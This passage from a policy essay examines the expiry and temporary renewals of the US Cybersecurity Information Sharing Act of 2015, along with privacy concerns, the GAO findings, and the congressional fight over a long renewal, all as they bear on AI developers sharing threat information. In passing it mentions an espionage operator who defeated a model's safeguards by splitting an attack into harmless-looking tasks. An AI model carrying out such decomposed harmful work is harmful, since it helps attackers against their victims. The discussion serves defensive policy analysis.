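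The 2015 Act also allows companies to share indicators that the 1986 law would otherwise forbid them to disclose, because it authorises sharing "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A developer may therefore share an extract from a conversation if it is necessary to describe how an attacker defeats a security control. But the last category in the definition of an indicator, "any other attribute", excludes whatever another law forbids disclosing, so the 1986 law still applies to an extract that fits only that category.

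In the espionage case, Anthropic could probably share the instruction that split an attack into harmless-looking tasks, because it describes a method of attack. Sharing a message in which the same operator complained about his manager would be much harder to justify, even though it might help identify him. Developers also lose this way around the older law whenever the 2015 Act expires, so a lapse is riskier for them than for a security firm that mainly shares addresses.

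### Privacy and the case for speed

Privacy was one of the main concerns when Congress debated the bill in 2015. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other campaigners opposed it, partly because they found its definitions vague and its immunity too broad. Some of their worries still apply to the text. A company has to remove unrelated personal information only if it knows the information is there. Reports sent through the DHS channel go on to other parts of the government, and the U.S. Code lists seven departments and offices as "appropriate" recipients, including Defense, Justice and the Director of National Intelligence. They may use the reports for some purposes beyond computer security, such as prosecuting identity theft. If an agency wrongly shares someone's personal information, its procedures must include notifying that person, but only if he or she is a "United States person", so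 a Claude user in Ghana would not have to be told.

The best answer to these objections is that recent reviews by inspectors general found no case in which personal information was shared in violation of the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service. But those reviews cover a system built mainly for technical indicators, such as internet addresses, which reveal little about most people. A conversation with a chatbot may include a patient's name or the details of a divorce, so the reviews are only weak evidence about how personal information in such conversations would be handled.

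Industry's main argument is about speed. On 1 November 2026, 35 business associations, representing banks, hospitals, water utilities and others, wrote to congressional leaders that AI systems can find and exploit flaws at machine speed. According to MeriTalk, they argued that defenders can keep pace only if they know they are legally protected when they share. The argument is sound within its limits, since a legal review could easily use up the lead time in the phishing example, though the associations also have an obvious interest in protection from lawsuits.

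GAO's report of 20 November supports industry on this point. Several of the experts GAO consulted named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and better threat sharing is one of the report's 16 policy options. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the experts also thought that uncertainty about liability made companies reluctant to share information about AI tools, and that the Act's age made AI-specific threats difficult to report. GAO based its findings on documents, interviews and a multi-day meeting of experts, so they reflect informed opinion, not a count of warnings that companies withheld.

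GAO lists closing AI-related privacy gaps as an option under the same goal as better sharing. Privacy and sharing conflict less if developers share patterns of behaviour instead of conversations. For example, Anthropic could describe how the accounts in the espionage campaign behaved, and OpenAI could search for the same behaviour without reading anything Anthropic's customers had written. The police would still need the actual conversations, and they can ask a judge for them.

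### Two lapses

Congress gave the Act a life of ten years and has not agreed on a lasting renewal since:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expires |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress revives it until 30 January 2026 in a temporary funding law |
| December 2025 | The final version of the annual defence bill leaves out a renewal |
| 30 January 2026 | The Act expires again |
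| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signs a funding bill that extends it until 30 September |
| September 2026 | Another temporary funding bill extends it until 11 December |

The first lapse lasted six weeks and the second three days. Information that companies shared before a lapse stayed protected, but information they shared during one was not protected at the time. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes the February renewal as retroactive to 30 September 2025, while Fein (2026), of the law firm Covington, mentions only a new expiry date. If Wiley is right, the Act now covers whatever Anthropic told American partners about the espionage campaign in October 2025, though Anthropic could not have known at the time that it would.

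There is little evidence that sharing fell during the lapses. About a month into the first lapse, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). Daniel hasn't seen "too much change" either, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. But The Record wrote in July 2026 that the lapse had left federal officials "in the dark", which is hard to reconcile with Andersen's statement.

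Andersen had a reason to sound reassuring. Activity on his agency's automated system is also a poor measure of how much companies share. Participants sign an agreement and connect a server, which then exchanges indicators with the government's server automatically. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported that CISA had said it would keep the system running through a lapse. But most of the indicators come from government agencies, so the system could look busy even if companies sent nothing. Cuts to CISA's staff make it even harder to tell what companies are doing. Daniel says the agency now issues fewer alerts, and blames a shortage of people and money.

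The newcomers who never start sharing may matter most for AI, though nobody can count the agreements they didn't make. Banks and security firms have shared indicators for years, and their lawyers already have forms for it. An AI developer still drafting its first agreement with a hospital network has to decide whether to rely on a law that might expire before anyone signs.

### Meetings without legal cover

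The 2015 Act protects specific kinds of information, but it does little to protect frank discussion. For example, officials planning for an attack would find it useful to know that only one engineer at a power company can restart a substation by hand, but that fact is hardly a cyber threat indicator. Companies used to discuss such matters with officials in the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which was exempt from the open-meeting rules for federal advisory committees. DHS ended CIPAC in March 2025.

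ANCHOR-CI, CIPAC's successor, which DHS announced in July 2026, restores the meetings. But the document that set it up omits the legal protections that let executives discuss incidents under CIPAC with less fear of antitrust trouble or of their regulators, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, the security chief of Health-ISAC, the health sector's sharing centre, wants the government to address the legal risks that keep companies from talking about sensitive incidents.

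A hospital can still report an attacker's address under the 2015 Act, but it may be less willing to explain to a meeting of competitors and officials why it took a week to notice the attacker. When the Act lapsed for six weeks in 2025, companies had the protection of neither the Act nor CIPAC.

### Section 1706 and Senator Paul

The most promising route to a long renewal is Section 1706 of the annual defence bill, which would extend the Act through 2035. The House passed the bill on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212. MeriTalk reports that the section would also add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure, update the government's sharing procedures and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time.

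To settle the doubtful items, Congress would have to specify whether a model's safeguards count as security controls and whether mass copying of its answers counts as a threat; defining AI would not be enough. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal of the current text to give lawmakers time to add these details. Extending the law to 2035 would give companies more certainty but remove the deadline that might make Congress revisit the definitions.

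Hardly any senators object to the Act's contents. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to ban federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. He has been angry that CISA, under President Biden, tried to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of confusing the law with the agency. Paul's ban may be worth debating, but it has very little to do with sharing data such as hostile internet addresses.

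The Senate's defence bill stalled for other reasons. A vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, when Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the bill's cost. Negotiators from both chambers have since been working on a final version, but they had not released it by early December, so it is not publicly known whether it includes Section 1706. Congress could instead extend the law temporarily again in a funding bill. It needs to pass a funding bill anyway, because the government's current funding also runs out on 11 December, as Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* notes.

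A short extension might be enough for the Act's supporters, because Paul is due to lose the chair in January to Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Hassan co-sponsored Peters's bill to renew the Act for ten years without changes. If Congress passes neither bill in time, the Act will lapse for the third time in under 15 months. A developer that discovers on 12 December that a customer is preparing an attack would then have to decide whether to warn the victim without the Act's protection.
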